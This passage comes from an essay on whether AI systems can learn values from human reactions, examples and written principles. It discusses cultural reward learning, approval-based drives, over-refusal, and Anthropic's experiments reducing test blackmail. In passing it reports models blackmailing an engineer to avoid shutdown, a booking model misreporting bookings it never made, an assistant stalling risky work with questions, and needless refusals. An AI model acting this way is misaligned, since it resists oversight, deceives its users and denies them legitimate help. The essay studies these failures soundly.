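Both reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, which was the point of the game. With that value scaled to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function trained on Latino players and 0.08 in the one trained on white players. These numbers resemble λ in Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula, the weight a person gives to a partner's reward. The researchers also tested the functions on six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the one trained on Latino players favoured sharing more than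 the other did in all six.

In the donation task that followed, a program and a poorer neighbour each lost 1 or 2 units of money per step, and the program received the larger salary. The program could keep its money or give the neighbour 1 unit. It earned 1 point while it had money and 0.27 or 0.08 while the neighbour had some, and it lost a point whenever its own money ran out. The program with the higher weight donated more often.

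A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a donation keeps the neighbour in money for one more step, but carries a risk p of leaving the donor with nothing for one step. Running out costs the donor 2 points, one that it fails to earn and one as a penalty. With a weight w on the neighbour's money, donating is worthwhile when:

p < w / 2

The program with a weight of 0.27 should donate when the risk is below 13.5%, and the one with 0.08 only when it is below 4%, so the difference in donations follows almost automatically from the weights. The harder step is recognising that an onion in another chef's hands is like money in a neighbour's pocket, and the researchers acknowledge that they made that connection by hand. Their experiment shows that a system can estimate a degree of generosity from behaviour and that people can then reuse the estimate elsewhere, but not that a system can work out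 for itself where the value applies.

Nobody checked whether the participants would have donated in the same pattern. They might not have. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The two groups also differed in gender as well as ethnicity. Women made up 78% of the white group and 52% of the Latino group, so the reward functions may partly reflect gender. Everyone received the same payment however much soup they delivered, so generous participants lost points but no money.

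Sharing also depended on how people had just been treated. In a middle round, participants worked in the worse kitchen, and the computer helped half of them. Those it helped shared considerably more in the last round, while the others hardly changed. A system trained only on the first round would mistake generosity for a fixed trait of the group.

The system learned only from what people did, never from how anyone reacted, and this matters most for the case in favour. A closer test would let the system refuse to share and then learn from the other player's annoyance. The system would have to work out whether the player was annoyed about the refusal or about losing.

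Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, suggested to the University of Washington that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it there. The team warns that such a system could learn a group's prejudices as easily as its generosity, and proposes filtering its inputs and outputs. But someone has to decide what counts as prejudice, so even this approach relies partly on explicitly stated values.

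### What else the learner might need

Records of behaviour can mislead even about simple wishes. In one test, a child receives whichever tray of treats they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two, although they know the rule. A system that looked only at what they chose to receive would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this example to argue that an AI needs a theory of what values are, not just a list of preferences.

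He proposes that values are concepts people have come to feel good or bad about because the situations they cover brought rewards or harm in the past. The feeling depends on context, so a familiar street can become unpleasant to someone walking alone at night. An AI would first identify what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar situation, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it.

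On this view, the AI learns from Ana's wince at the mushroom about a feeling attached to one of her concepts, which is more cautious than concluding that the mushroom is dangerous. But the view also counts the aunt's terror of grass snakes as one of her values, so an AI that served her values would help her avoid harmless snakes for life. She might wish she weren't afraid, and Sotala can represent that wish as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a fearful person. He concedes, though, that his framework doesn't fully explain how people come to act against such wishes, and that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

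As a safeguard, he also suggests that the AI check before acting whether the person would approve of the action, given their existing values. This should stop the AI from changing someone's mind just to make them easier to please. It could also limit flattery, provided the map is right about what the person would approve of.

Another proposal is to make an AI sensitive to disapproval. The AI would detect displeasure in people's voices, faces and posture, and one of its goals would be to keep expected disapproval low. Children conform to norms before they can reason about them. No list of rules covers every situation, but people's reactions can reveal mistakes that nobody foresaw. The AI would judge each action by how an imagined audience would react, so that it stays honest when it is alone. It would also give the wider society's expected disapproval more weight than pressure from one insistent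 person. Eventually it would learn to question convention, as some adults do.

This would usefully make an AI hold back in unfamiliar situations. But people who show their displeasure loudly would have more influence than quiet people, and the imagined audience would reproduce any prejudice in the reactions it was built from. The final stage is the hardest, because a system whose goal is to avoid disapproval has little reason to question that disapproval.

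The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that ordinary rewards can produce a conscience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain has one system that learns during a lifetime and another, mostly hardwired, that determines what the first should aim for. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that the hardwired system includes an "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them, or when they merely imagine their friends' approval. They can therefore take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

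Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner presses a reward button when they notice that it has followed a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following rules, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues' booking model did when it reported bookings it hadn't made. The human reward instead responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so hiding an action from others doesn't stop it.

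According to Byrnes, nobody yet knows how to build such a reward into an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, but he takes no position on whether this will last as they become more powerful. In a comment on the same essay, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AI with general abilities like a human's. He also acknowledges, in the discussion of *Social drives 2*, that the groups of brain cells his theory requires haven't been identified.

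In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the view that people inherit mental machinery specialised for rules. She argues instead that cultural evolution explains how people come to follow norms. If she is right, an AI might be able to learn more of this machinery from people than Byrnes's account suggests. But her argument is about machinery for rules, so a general liking for approval could still be innate.

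One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that people also punish harmless violations, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied with an example in which Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. Carol can win Doris's approval by wearing them, and also by getting angry at someone who doesn't. If the drive works this way, it makes people care as sincerely about clothes as about honesty. An AI built with the same drive might hold its values sincerely, but those values could still be wrong.

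### The case against

The opposing argument draws on what goes wrong when animals, people and models learn from reactions:

1. A reaction usually fits several explanations.
2. The learner's existing biases help decide which explanation it adopts.
3. An aversion keeps the learner away from the evidence that would correct it.
4. So an AI trained on reactions will hold some mistaken aversions.

The conclusion is almost certainly true, partly because it claims so little. If a model learned 10,000 aversions and 99.9% of them were sound, it would still have ten mistaken ones. Every adult has mistaken aversions too, and few people conclude that children should stop watching their parents. The argument also needs the premise that the mistakes would be serious or that another method would produce fewer.

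Biases can also help, because a learner without any couldn't choose between possible explanations for a reaction. Monkeys that saw a demonstrator panic at a snake and flowers together attributed the panic to the snake. A language model trained on text about poisonous mushrooms will probably interpret Ana's wince better than one that wasn't.

The claim about missing evidence is the weakest of the three. It fits dialect bias, which few people test for, better than it fits over-refusal, which users complain about.

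The argument against reactions also applies to other ways of teaching values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of wishes and mistakes. Raters can pass on their prejudices, and a writer may warn against something only because an earlier book did. If ambiguity and bias were enough to rule out reactions, they would also rule out ratings, demonstrations and principles, which people have to write and models have to interpret.

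Reactions do have these faults to an unusual degree. People often react before anyone knows an answer's consequences, they may be reacting to something other than the answer, and they rarely give a reason. An expert can at least wait to see the consequences before rating an answer.

But reactions also come from people who will never rate answers for a company or help write its principles, and they concern situations the company didn't foresee. A developer who ignored them would leave more decisions about values to its own staff. When users keep getting annoyed, it seems better to investigate why than to reward the model directly for making the annoyance stop.

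### How a chatbot's position differs from a child's

A child who wrongly trusts a parent's calm about a hot stove gets burned and learns from it. A chatbot has no body, and it may never receive evidence that its advice was bad. The reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they suggest that such agents could detect unintended consequences and adjust, with user feedback refining their rewards. This approach suits programming, where a failure shows up within seconds, better than medicine, where a trial can take years.

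On the other hand, developers can test what a chatbot has learned to avoid without putting a life at risk. In the simulation by Lindström and colleagues, a group could keep avoiding a safe option forever because nobody would try it first. A developer can try the avoided option at little risk, for example by having a copy of the model answer 1,000 requests that it would normally refuse, showing the answers only to experts, and counting how many were harmful.

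Copying an AI model multiplies its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistaken aversion affects one request in 100,000. A doctor with 100,000 appointments in a career would make the mistake about once, but a model that answers 100 million requests a day would make it 1,000 times a day. At that scale, somebody is more likely to notice, and one correction can reach every user. But comparing copies won't reveal the mistake, because they all share the same aversion. A thousand refusals from the same model are no more evidence of danger than one, and there are no newcomers without the aversion to try what the others avoid.

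A chatbot can also ask what a reaction meant. In the earlier example with a harmful cue and a forbidden one, two winces left the explanations equally likely, and no number of further winces could change that. Suppose the observer asks whether a cue is dangerous or just against the rules, and people answer correctly 80% of the time. The reply "dangerous" then moves the odds that the cue is dangerous from even to 4 to 1.

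Asking people questions has limits. Users tire of being asked, and they don't always know why they reacted as they did. Someone who likes flattery may sincerely say the flattering answer was better. An assistant can also learn to ask questions to put off risky work, as Cursor's did.

### Teaching with written reasons

Unlike monkeys, which can't tell each other why they avoid snakes, developers can explain to a language model why it should avoid something. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include.

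One of their reasons is that narrow training can have broad effects. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. It would then have a mistaken, general aversion to anything that might attract blame. The document also treats excessive caution as a real downside and says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'".

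Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports experiments on whether models behave better when their training examples include reasons. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

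The company then tried training data that looked very different from the tests. In these examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they were unrelated to the test scenarios.

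These results fit the idea that examples of good behaviour are ambiguous. A model trained only on them could learn a real value or just how to act in one kind of scene. A stated reason makes the model more likely to learn the value, as the documents about cheese did in the work of Li, Wichers and colleagues. The advice examples are the best evidence for this, because a model couldn't do well on the tests by imitating them directly.

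But the experiments didn't compare reasons with human reactions. The examples of good behaviour were the model's own answers, which Anthropic had filtered. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour came mostly from the model's original training on text. It also thinks later training failed to discourage the misbehaviour once models began using tools, because that training relied largely on human feedback about chats. Feedback on more varied situations might have worked better.

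The company was also testing its own models, and it acknowledges that its methods can't rule out that Claude would choose catastrophic action. A model can learn to write admirable reasons without acting on them, but the fall in misbehaviour suggests that the training also changed how the models acted, at least in the situations tested.

A written principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for its models, not a claim that they already meet it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Spec since training the older models.

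Principles can also contain mistaken aversions, because the people who write them have them too. But anyone can read a published principle and object to it, whereas Mire and colleagues needed an experiment to expose the reward models' dialect bias. Knowing the reason for a principle also helps Claude tell where it stops applying. If Claude recommends professional help because some problems need treatment, it has no reason to repeat the advice to someone who is already seeing a therapist and wants help writing a letter.

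Anthropic found that teaching principles and showing examples worked best together, and human reactions could supplement both. Suppose many users get annoyed when a chatbot recommends a therapist. If the chatbot is rewarded only for avoiding annoyance, it will learn to stop recommending therapists, even to people who badly need one. If developers have written down the reason for recommending a therapist, they can check which of the annoyed users it applied to and correct the chatbot only for the others.
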